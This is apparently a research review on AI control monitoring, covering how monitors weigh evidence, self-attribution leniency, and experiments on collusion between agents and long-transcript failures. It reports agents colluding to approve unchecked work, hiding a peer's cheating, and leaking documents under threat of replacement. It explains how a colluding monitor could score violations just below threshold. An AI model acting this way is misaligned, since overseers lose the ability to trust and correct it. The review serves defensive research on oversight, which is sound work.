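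Schirmer and colleagues found that the plain threshold was competitive with the same ratio test, and faster. On mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. But they measured each method's speed only on the failures it caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late looks slower. A plain threshold may do well because the monitor's latest score already reflects the whole record up to that point. Both teams were looking for wrong answers or harmful replies, and no agent in their tests was trying to keep its steps inconspicuous.

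### When the errors are correlated

The figure of 3 standard deviations in the 100-step example holds only if the monitor's errors at different steps are independent. If the monitor misunderstands the project at the start, for example by mistaking the test database for the live one, all its later scores will be too high, and adding them up won't cancel the error. If the errors at every pair of steps have a correlation of just 0.1, the same evidence falls from 3 standard deviations to about 0.9.

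The usual formula for this converts *n* correlated observations into a smaller number of independent ones:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between errors. With 100 steps and a correlation of 0.1, *n*_eff is about 9.2, so the monitor gets about as much evidence as it would from nine independent steps. A longer run hardly helps, because *n*_eff cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 10. The evidence would stay below 0.95 standard deviations even after 10,000 steps. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

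An overseer who overlooks the correlation will also flag far too many harmless runs, because a threshold meant to flag 0.13% of them would flag about 18%. The effect is much smaller if only errors at nearby steps are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1 between neighbouring steps and fades quickly with distance, the evidence falls only to about 2.7 standard deviations.

### Reading the same record again

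An overseer could also have the monitor read the record several times and combine the scores. This reduces the effect of random variation, which is considerable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked two older OpenAI models which of two good answers was better for each of 29 questions, and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 readings to match the 50-reading verdict 95% of the time. Most of the pairs were chosen to be close calls, so verdicts on clear cases should vary less.

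A majority of 50 readings shows a model's usual verdict, which may be consistently wrong. Even after 50 readings, one of Yagubyan's two models favored the answer shown first on 21 of the 29 questions. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) separates random noise from judge bias in a formula for the uncertainty of a benchmark score. More readings shrink the noise terms, but only more judges shrink the term for a judge's own leniency or strictness. A bias that all the judges share doesn't appear in the formula, because it is already part of the average. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between repeated readings by one judge.

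Averaging can even make detection worse. Suppose an unbiased monitor would give the billing trajectory a score of 70, but the actual monitor scores it 20 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the threshold is 60, noise pushes a single reading above it about 25% of the time. The average of 25 independent readings almost never exceeds 60, because it stays near 50 with a standard deviation of only 3. Flagging the run if any one of the 25 readings exceeds the threshold would catch it almost every time, but false alarms would accumulate over readings just as they do over steps.

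### Panels of different models

Even different models share errors, so a group of judges gives less independent evidence than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. All three apply the formula for *n*_eff to the judges' errors.

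| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's full panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were correlated.

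The row with three leading models is the most troubling for untrusted monitoring, because the models come from competing companies. Hossain and colleagues found that the three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since every accurate judge would be marked wrong on the same items. Separately, two copies of a small model that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of about 0.36 to 0.39. The evidence on model families is mixed. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, while Hossain and colleagues found more correlation within families on one dataset and less on another.

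Weaker models may be more useful as a second opinion than their accuracy suggests. The errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%), so adding independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough. All these judges rated short texts, so their errors could be more or less correlated on agent trajectories.

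### What silence is worth

The likelihood ratio also measures how much evidence a monitor's silence provides. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It stays silent on 20% of bad runs and 99.9% of harmless ones, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2, which divides the odds of misbehaviour by about five. A colluding monitor that never flags its partner is silent on every run, bad or harmless, so the ratio is 1 and the overseer learns nothing from its silence. Sadhuka and colleagues point out more generally that no test can do better than guessing when scores look the same for good and bad runs.

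Repeated silence from a colluding monitor adds no evidence, because each silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying 1 by itself still gives 1. This limits what an overseer can learn from a monitor that might be colluding. If the hypothetical monitor is certainly honest, five independent readings without a flag reduce the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of about 3,000. If there is a 10% chance that it is colluding, the same five readings reduce them by a factor of about 10. A thousand readings would do hardly any better, because the remaining doubt is about whether the monitor is colluding.

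A monitor with a 10% chance of colluding flags somewhat fewer bad runs, but its flags are nearly as strong evidence as those from a monitor known to be honest. This does not hold if a colluding monitor would raise many false flags to overwhelm reviewers.

### Rare misbehaviour among millions of runs

Most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even when each has a high likelihood ratio, if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a developer's agents produce 10 million trajectories and 100 of them are bad. A monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 80 of the bad trajectories and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 126 is correct. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 800, but the odds against misbehaviour started at about 100,000 to 1, so they are still about 125 to 1 after the flag.

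Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so the catch rate matters much less in this example than the false alarm rate. If it caught every intrusion but had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would ignore them.

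Reviewers of AI agents could end up in the same position. At ten minutes per flag, the 10,080 flags in the example would take 1,680 hours, most of a working year for one person. Someone who reviewed 20 flags a day would see a real case about once in six working days and would have good reason to start skimming. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and analyses policies that use a waiting time. A developer can similarly wait by collecting more evidence on a flagged run before a person opens it.

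A second automated filter is one way to collect more evidence. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 99% of the false ones, reviewers receive 172 flagged runs, of which 72 are real cases. This assumes the filter does as well on flagged runs as on runs in general. A copy of the first monitor would probably flag many of the same harmless runs, so it would remove far fewer of them. An auditor who sampled unflagged runs at random would have to open about half a million to find one of the 20 bad ones.

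Small test sets can't establish whether a false positive rate is low enough. If a monitor flags none of 500 harmless test runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 60,000 false flags in the example. Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure needs at least log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) harmless runs, where *α* is the permitted false alarm rate and *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it. A limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence requires about 3,000 runs, and with that few, the threshold has to be set at the highest score among them. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0008%, and confirming that would take about 375,000 harmless runs.

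These must be complete runs that resemble real work in length and variety. Three thousand runs on the same ten projects would have correlated errors and provide much less evidence. Real traffic is easy to collect, and a random sample of 3,000 trajectories from the example would have only about a 3% chance of including a bad one, so the developer could treat them all as harmless without reading them. There is no comparable supply of real misbehaviour, so developers mostly have to estimate the catch rate from staged cases.

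## Experiments on leniency and collusion between models

Testing a monitor on staged cases can make it look more reliable than it is, especially if it will be reviewing its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions for correctness or risk. The researchers changed only where each action appeared in the conversation.

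A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some written by the user and some by the model. In the baseline, the researchers started a fresh conversation, put the action in the user's turn and asked the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appeared in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked about it. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. In the billing task, the baseline would be like giving the step 152 script to a fresh copy of the agent, and the previous-turn condition would be like asking the agent itself at step 153 whether the script had been safe.

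The tests covered two kinds of coding work and two kinds of computer use:

- **Correctness of code.** Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated them. Automated tests established which patches worked. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.
- **Security of code.** The researchers planted comments in the project files that asked for insecure code. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that a model reads during its task. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instruction, so every patch was unsafe.
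- **Prewritten computer tasks.** Half of these 200 scenarios involved phishing or scam emails. The rest included fake technical support, malware pop-ups and legitimate system notices.
- **A simulated office.** An AI assistant with access to company email was under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents.

### What changed when the action was the model's own

For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues report the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a better score than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated a patch from its own previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Working and failing patches became harder to tell apart because the ratings of failing patches rose more.

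In one of the security settings, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real document leak a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. All the models showed the bias in at least some settings, but not necessarily in all of them.

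Stating who wrote the patch had little effect. The researchers put the same insecure patches in fresh conversations and told the monitor that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. A given model's average scores typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the conversation showed the patch as the model's earlier work.

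This is fairly good news for developers who use a copy of the agent as its monitor. The copy normally receives the agent's record as a document in a new conversation, which is close to the baseline condition, where a model rating its own patches reached an AUROC of 0.99. The bias is a bigger problem for developers who ask the agent a follow-up question about its own work, which is tempting because it is simple and reuses computation already done on the transcript. Khullar and colleagues advise moving the transcript and the action into a new context instead. But they did not test realistic work with many turns, so a fresh copy that reads 200 steps could still be lenient for other reasons.

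### Why fixed examples overrate the monitor

The bias was much weaker when another model or a person had actually produced the action in the monitor's own turn. In the test of code correctness, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 for patches from another model, even though the conversation presented them as the monitor's own.

Developers usually test a monitor on examples prepared in advance. Suppose a developer puts such examples in the monitor's earlier turns, measures an AUROC of 0.99, and chooses a threshold that catches 95% of bad patches and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Once deployed, the monitor judges patches that it has just written. If the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, and only the bad patches get better scores, which lowers the AUROC to 0.89, the same threshold catches about 54% of bad patches, and the original test would not have warned the developer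 of this drop.

The paper is inconsistent about which model was the monitor when it compares a model's own patches with another's. The text attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, but in one caption Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches and GPT-5 rates its own. If the caption is right, the monitor changed along with the author of the patch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a model rating its own work. A comparison of many pairs of author and rater gives better evidence, and there the bias was concentrated where the two were the same model. The bias can also appear with fixed examples, since the prewritten computer tasks produced noticeable shifts too.

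### Why this is not collusion

Khullar and colleagues think the bias probably has a different cause from deliberate collusion, because it appears in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. They compare it to how people defend decisions they have already made, but they have not established what causes it in models. In their results, the monitors also mostly ignored the information that they had written a patch. A monitor trying to protect its own work should have used that information, which makes it more doubtful that these monitors were doing so.

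Khullar and colleagues conclude that a monitor that isn't deliberately scheming can still fail in ways that look like collusion, so such a failure is not decisive evidence of scheming. Their result on stated authorship also helps interpret the test proposed earlier, in which an auditor tells a monitor that the agent is a copy of the monitor. If honest monitors barely react to being told this, a monitor that becomes much more lenient is worth investigating.

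### Preferring one's own text

Earlier research tested whether models favour their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and found a link between this ability and a preference for that text. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that the link is a correlation. A model might write in a style it rates highly, and would then rate that style highly from any writer. Models might also give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own.

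Lehr and colleagues therefore varied how a model identified itself. They gave it two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. Through its public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through the API, where the model did not reliably identify itself correctly, the figure was 53%, no different from chance. Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%. A line that falsely identified it as Gemini lowered the figure to 0.2%, meaning that the model almost always favoured Gemini.

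Gemini's preference for itself over GPT was the only one that did not reverse under a false identity, but it fell to about chance. To check whether the name alone was responsible, the researchers also tried the line "You are not ChatGPT", which did not produce the same preference for GPT. They report that self-preference also affected evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies.

A model's preference for its own text is a different problem from its leniency toward its own actions. The preference is a choice between different texts, and it can be justified because a strong model's text may be better. Khullar and colleagues measured leniency with the action held fixed, so the action's quality could not explain the change in score. A fresh conversation should remove most of the leniency that comes from a monitor seeing an action as its own, and withholding the agent's name should prevent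 a preference based on names. Neither remedy would stop a monitor from giving better scores to code that it finds familiar.

It is unclear how much a model's preference for its own name matters in monitoring. Attaching "wonderful" to a name is a very different task from deciding whether a script broke a rule, and author names barely changed the scores in Khullar and colleagues' security test.

### Reviewers that stop checking each other

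A single model can show these biases. Experiments with two or more agents test whether the agents also cooperate in ways their instructions forbid. In one design, agents review each other's work without being told to collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used this design to study what happens after two agents have got into the habit of approving everything.

*PROVE* (2026) tries to train agents not to accept each other's work when a rule forbids it. In each round, two agents check separate pieces of code for bugs, exchange messages, and accept or reject each other's conclusion. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. The reward encourages breaking the rule, because it pays 10 points for a verdict that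 matches whether the other agent's work was correct, and the paper reports that the work is correct in 87% of rounds. An agent that follows the rule therefore learns in 87% of rounds that its verdict was wrong.

Shi, Zhang and Yang, who created the task, found that in 94% of runs across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at some point. Some pairs agreed on this openly. One Gemini agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other pairs, an agent relaxed the rule privately. In Cahyono's experiment, pairs that never received a reward never accepted together, so the models did not start out inclined to approve each other's work without checking it.

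Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had accepted in the same round twice, saved the pair's history, and continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted, for 15 saved histories per model.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
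| Reward stops and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Penalties seem to work only when the agent knows what they are for, and even then they worked well on only one of the three models. Erasing both memories stopped the behaviour every time, but after partial erasure it continued in eight of nine combinations of model and type of memory.

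Replacing one agent ended the joint approvals only if the reward had also stopped. The new agent then followed the rule, but its partner still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its own verdicts for the three models. If the reward continued, the new agent often learned to accept as well. Even when the new agent came from a different developer, joint approvals returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, so mixing providers, as Idowu and colleagues recommend, would not have helped much here.

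It is debatable whether this is deliberate collusion. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, the agents that had been approving everything read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Their earlier approvals therefore look more like carelessness about evidence than an attempt to protect each other from discovery.

It also does not look much like the inspectors' deal, in which each keeps quiet for fear that the other will retaliate. Each agent's reward depended on its own verdict, and the remaining agent kept accepting when paired with a newcomer that rejected its work. The partner still had some influence, since the GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often with the newcomer than with their old partner.

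A monitor with no memory between runs could still learn something similar in training if its developer scored it only on whether each approved run turned out fine. Cahyono's rates may be higher than those in other settings, because the experiment used one artificial game with an impossible rule and followed only pairs that had started approving within ten rounds.

### Keeping quiet about a cheating teammate

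A closer parallel to a missing warning is an agent that sees another agent cheat and doesn't report it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated and counted how many mentioned the cheating in their final report. Only 29.0% mentioned it. Among agents that expected an auditor, 31.0% did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

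Reporting rates varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus reported the peer in 90.0% of cases without an expected auditor and 96.7% with one, and Claude Sonnet did so in 86.7% of cases either way. The other models reported it in 0% to 20.0% of cases. In this experiment, a developer's choice of monitor would have affected the reporting rate far more than announcing an audit.

These agents were teammates, and a monitor whose only job is to report violations might behave differently. The low reporting rate may also have causes other than loyalty to the peer. An agent may have left out the cheating because it did not consider it relevant to its report, or because it had cheated too. Cheating was common, at 56% to 66% in the conditions that the main tests compared.

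### Telling market agents that someone is watching

AI researchers have borrowed economists' experiments on collusion between sellers because the outcome is easy to measure. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model (about 7 billion parameters) that set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The copies could not send messages, but each could see the other's past prices.

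In this market, sellers who compete fully charge about $1.47, and sellers who act as a monopoly charge about $1.93. The paper scales the sellers' profits so that 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the monopoly outcome. When instructed to maximise profit, with no mention of collusion, the copies charged $1.67 on average and scored 0.44.

The researchers then told the sellers that the government was watching their behaviour, their thoughts or both. They repeated this with two prompts, hinting at the benefits of cooperation in one and openly asking for collusion in the other.

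| Instruction to the sellers | No mention of watching | Behaviour watched | Thoughts watched | Both watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.10 to 0.23 on either side of these figures, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.28 could be chance. The intervals do not overlap in only one of the nine comparisons with an unwatched row, the rise from 0.32 to 0.62 when sellers with a hint to cooperate learned that someone was watching their thoughts. This single result is weak evidence that watching thoughts backfires, but the table provides no evidence that announcing surveillance reliably reduces collusion in this model.

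The paper also reports a gap between the sellers' reasoning and their prices. When the researchers altered the model's internal state, its score ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but none of the seven AI judges that read the reasoning tracked the change.

High profits are an imperfect sign of collusion when the sellers are not very competent. When the researchers described the same problem with abstract variables instead of prices and profits, the small model charged about $2.83, well above the monopoly price, and earned less than it would have under full competition. Telling the model to avoid collusion raised its average price to $1.90 and reduced its profits. Some prices in the main experiment may therefore reflect poor judgement that happened to benefit both sellers.

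GPT-5.4, a stronger model, followed the instruction not to collude. It scored 0.20 when told only to maximise profit, and 0.00, with an average price of $1.47, when also told to avoid collusion. This result limits the paper's claim that agents keep colluding when told not to.

### Honest groups that look collusive

Researchers also build detectors for collusion, and usually test them on agents instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found three ways such tests can exaggerate how well a detector works. They mainly studied *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its words.

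In the main task, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between two options. The evidence supports one option, but a hidden group of agents has instructions to push the other without anyone noticing. In a second task, a board reviews a flawed code change, and the hidden group has to get it approved. In 316 of 504 attempts, all the reviewers in the hidden group voted for approval.

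**Detection in the committee task depends heavily on seeing the result of the vote.** A rule that flags any group with a vote for the wrong option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without analyzing how the agents behaved, but it can't detect anything before the vote. Two language models that read the discussion reach an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A detector that needs the result would be of little use for stopping a bad decision.

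**The detector responds to the instruction to collude.** Mohsin and Rahman compared colluding agents with agents that received the same instruction but refused. A probe built with a published method could not distinguish the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.46. Their version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The best probe separated the groups perfectly at first, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model processed.

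The test also included other honest groups that resembled colluders. In one, the agents had private instructions and a private channel but used them for an honest purpose. In another, the agents openly preferred the option that colluders would push. In a third, the chair publicly favoured that option because of its cost. If a test compares colluders only with ordinary committees, a detector can succeed by flagging any group with a private channel.

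**The public discussion may contain no evidence.** In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. The strongest detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from what each agent had argued for in public caught only 5% of the attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. If a probe beats a detector that reads the discussion, it may therefore be only because the probe has access to the instruction.

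These warnings also apply to tests of untrusted monitors. If a test prompts every colluding monitor to protect the agent and gives no honest monitor a similar prompt, a detector may learn to recognise the prompt instead of the collusion. A useful comparison would include monitors that receive the same prompt but still report the agent.

### From instructed to unprompted collusion

Experiments in which models are told to collude can show whether they are able to, how much damage they could do, and whether a detector would catch them under those conditions. AI control researchers use such experiments to test how well a set of safeguards would work if a monitor did collude. The results provide little evidence about how often a monitor would collude without being told to.

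Giving agents a choice reduces the problem but does not remove it. Mohsin and Rahman told some agents to collude but said each could decide whether to go along. By a loose standard, which counted any agent that agreed in private or voted for the wrong option, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Without the instruction, a probe trained on these choices could still partly distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.73. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best version caught 45% of collusion attempts. The agents' choice was real, but the researchers had supplied the plan, the motive and the partners.

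Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents, so that no prompt mentioned it. Their best probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, which suggests that it responds to more than the words of an instruction. But a threshold set on the instructed cases would have flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The training examples came from agents that had followed an instruction, so the model had not developed the goal by itself.

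Unprompted collusion can also look different from prompted collusion. The best probe did no better than chance on the pairs of reviewers from Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89. The reviewers had not been told to hide anything and discussed their approvals openly. A monitor that silently shared the agent's aim would leave no such discussion, so the word-count classifier could easily fail on it.

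## Experiments on monitors that read long transcripts

A monitor's failure to flag a transcript is suspicious only if an honest monitor would probably have flagged it, and honest monitors often fail to do so when transcripts are long. Researchers measure transcript length in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word. *Classifier Context Rot*, by Martin and Roger, reports that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000.

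Language models have trouble with long inputs in general. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, found that models got worse as their input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying out a series of repeated words.

### Harmless runs that look worse than harmful ones

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a task in which an agent reads a user's email, works out how much she owes each of her friends, and pays them. They started from harmless transcripts of the task, rearranged steps whose order didn't matter, and inserted blocks of harmless email and file searches until the longest transcripts passed 50,000 tokens. Each harmful transcript had a harmless version that differed only in the violation. To spot the violation, a monitor had to find one detail, work out who held a certain role, add up several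 amounts, or apply a restriction the user had set.

Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, scored the records from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues subtracted the average score of the harmless records from that of the harmful ones. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, this gap could turn negative, meaning that the monitors rated the harmless records as more suspicious on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero in the longest records.

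Yang and colleagues think that a monitor that loses track of a long record becomes suspicious by default, but the way they lengthened the records allows another explanation. In two of the four kinds of test, inserted material made up at most about 10% of the record at 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, but about 47% at 30,000 to 40,000. A monitor could reasonably suspect an agent that spends half its run searching through unrelated email. This can't fully explain the result, because the gap also collapsed in the test that required adding up amounts, where inserted material never exceeded about 10% of the record.

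The monitors' instructions may have reduced the gap at every length. They stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, even though the monitors had to notice when an agent ignored a restriction.

Some monitors gave no score. In the test with several amounts, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 80% to 100% of the records, depending on their length, often because it mistook the task for a request to help launder money. A monitoring system that counts a refusal as "no flag" would treat those records as clean.

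### Missed actions in much longer records

Martin and Roger tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1) on transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. Adding 800,000 tokens of harmless coding activity made the models miss the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often. A miss rate can rise thirtyfold only if it starts at about 3% or lower, so the multiplier depends partly on how often the model missed these actions in the original transcripts.

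The monitors answered only yes or no. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the false positive rate precisely. Models may have differed in how readily they flagged transcripts, so Martin and Roger consider comparisons of the same model at different transcript lengths more reliable than comparisons between models. Even for a single model, yes-or-no answers can't fully separate a drop in detection ability from a higher threshold for flagging.

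The choice of threshold can explain why one study found too much suspicion and the other too little. When harmful and harmless records get similar scores, a low threshold causes false alarms by flagging both kinds, while a high threshold misses the harmful records by flagging neither.

Longer reasoning by the monitor usually raised the catch rate, though not for every model. Reminding the monitor throughout the transcript to look for dangerous actions helped with obvious cases but not with subtler ones. Martin and Roger also trained GPT-4.1 on monitoring examples. This greatly improved its performance on very similar tests but made no statistically significant difference on harder ones.

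Running the monitor several times during a run also raised the catch rate, but the cost grows quickly. If all 200 steps of the billing task are equally long, a monitor that rereads everything so far after each step reads the equivalent of 20,100 steps. If it does this after every 20 steps, it reads 1,100, still more than five times as much as a single pass. (Developers can store some of the computation between readings, which makes the real difference smaller.)

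### Keeping track of the evidence

A monitor that reads the whole transcript at once has all the evidence, so its errors come from failing to find or connect the relevant parts. Finding them can be very hard. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models looked for the decisive mistake in logs of tasks that teams of agents had failed. The models read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

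People found this difficult too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The models are now old and their mistakes were not deliberate, but the result suggests that even an honest monitor may cite the wrong steps when required to cite those behind its score.

Another method is to read the record in pieces and keep a running summary. In the billing task, the monitor might read steps 1 to 20 and write a short note, then read steps 21 to 40 with that note and update it, continuing this way to the end. It reads each step only once, so it uses about as much compute as a single pass, and it never has to handle a very long text. But it must choose what to keep before it has read the later steps that show what matters. At step 58 the agent has done nothing wrong, so the monitor may leave the live database's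 password out of its note. The login nearly a hundred steps later would then look ordinary.

In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how conversation length affects MAGE, a system of this kind. On a benchmark with increasingly long conversations, MAGE's safety score fell from 78% to 55%, while that of their own system, TRACE, fell only from 79% to 76%. But on three other benchmarks, MAGE was usually more accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned model. Because they were testing a competitor's method against their own, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

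The first part of TRACE reads the entire transcript and compresses the signs of risk into 16 internal vectors, which are lists of numbers. A second part then reads the original transcript alongside those vectors and gives a verdict. The vectors can direct it to the important passages, and anything they leave out is still in the transcript. TRACE requires roughly two full readings, and developers need labelled examples to train it. They also can't read the vectors to check which signs of risk the first part picked out. Hong, Wang and colleagues used models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help a leading model.

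### Writing down the facts first

A *ledger* is a more readable way to carry evidence forward. One model reads the whole record and writes a short factual account of the agent's actions, and a second model judges only that account. Yang and colleagues found that this restored the gap between harmful and harmless records to more than 1.5 points in most tests, even for the longest records. It also prevented refusals, because the first model only had to extract facts. However, the account was sometimes so neutral that the second model did not recognise the pattern as harmful.

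The comparison favoured the ledger because Yang and colleagues gave the ledger writer separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation. These provided a rough guide to what to look for, while the ordinary monitor had only general instructions.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all four of the earlier paper's authors, removed this advantage by having the ledgers written without giving the ledger writer the rules that would later be checked. The same 12-billion-parameter model wrote the ledgers, read them, and read the whole records for comparison. The table gives the AUROC for three of the paper's tests and the average number of tokens the monitor reads per check.

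| Test | Ledger only | Whole record | Tokens read (ledger / whole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, rules that combine several facts | 0.78 | 0.70 | 2,100 / 30,000 |
| Customer service, rules against a single action | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1,200 / 4,200 |
| Computer use, sabotage | 0.77 | 0.90 | 2,100 / 17,000 |

On the first test, a 31-billion-parameter model that read the whole record reached only 0.71. Shortening the record helped more on that test than using a larger monitor. But most of the ledger's advantage came from one rule about email recipients, and the smaller model caught up when it had to list the relevant actions before judging the whole record.

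The ledger did badly on computer use because it tended to leave out file contents and command outputs, which contained the evidence. The password at step 58 of the billing task is evidence of this kind. When Nagarajan and colleagues looked for hidden sabotage in general rather than breaches of particular rules, the larger model reading the whole record did best in all three settings they tried.

A ledger saves money only if the developer uses it more than once. On the office tasks, writing and checking a ledger took about 34,000 tokens, while reading the record directly took 30,000. Eight separate checks took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one. A ledger would suit a developer that returns to old records with new questions, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts.

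Writing the ledger still requires reading the long record. The office records had a median length of about 28,000 tokens, so these results don't show whether a ledger writer would still work well on records of 800,000 tokens.

### How honest errors hide a silent monitor

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) classified 1,200 misses by six weaker monitors on deliberately difficult cases. The monitor did not notice the harmful action in 621 misses, noticed only part of it in 34, accepted an innocent explanation in 273, and recognised the problem but scored it too low in 272. A colluding monitor could imitate any of these failures, for example by describing the action accurately and scoring it just below the threshold.

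A missed breach is stronger evidence of collusion when honest monitors rarely miss similar cases. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a monitor always stays silent to protect the agent, and then learns from a customer complaint that the monitor missed a real breach. The chance of collusion rises to 69% if an honest monitor would miss 5% of such breaches, but only to 22% if it would miss 40%.

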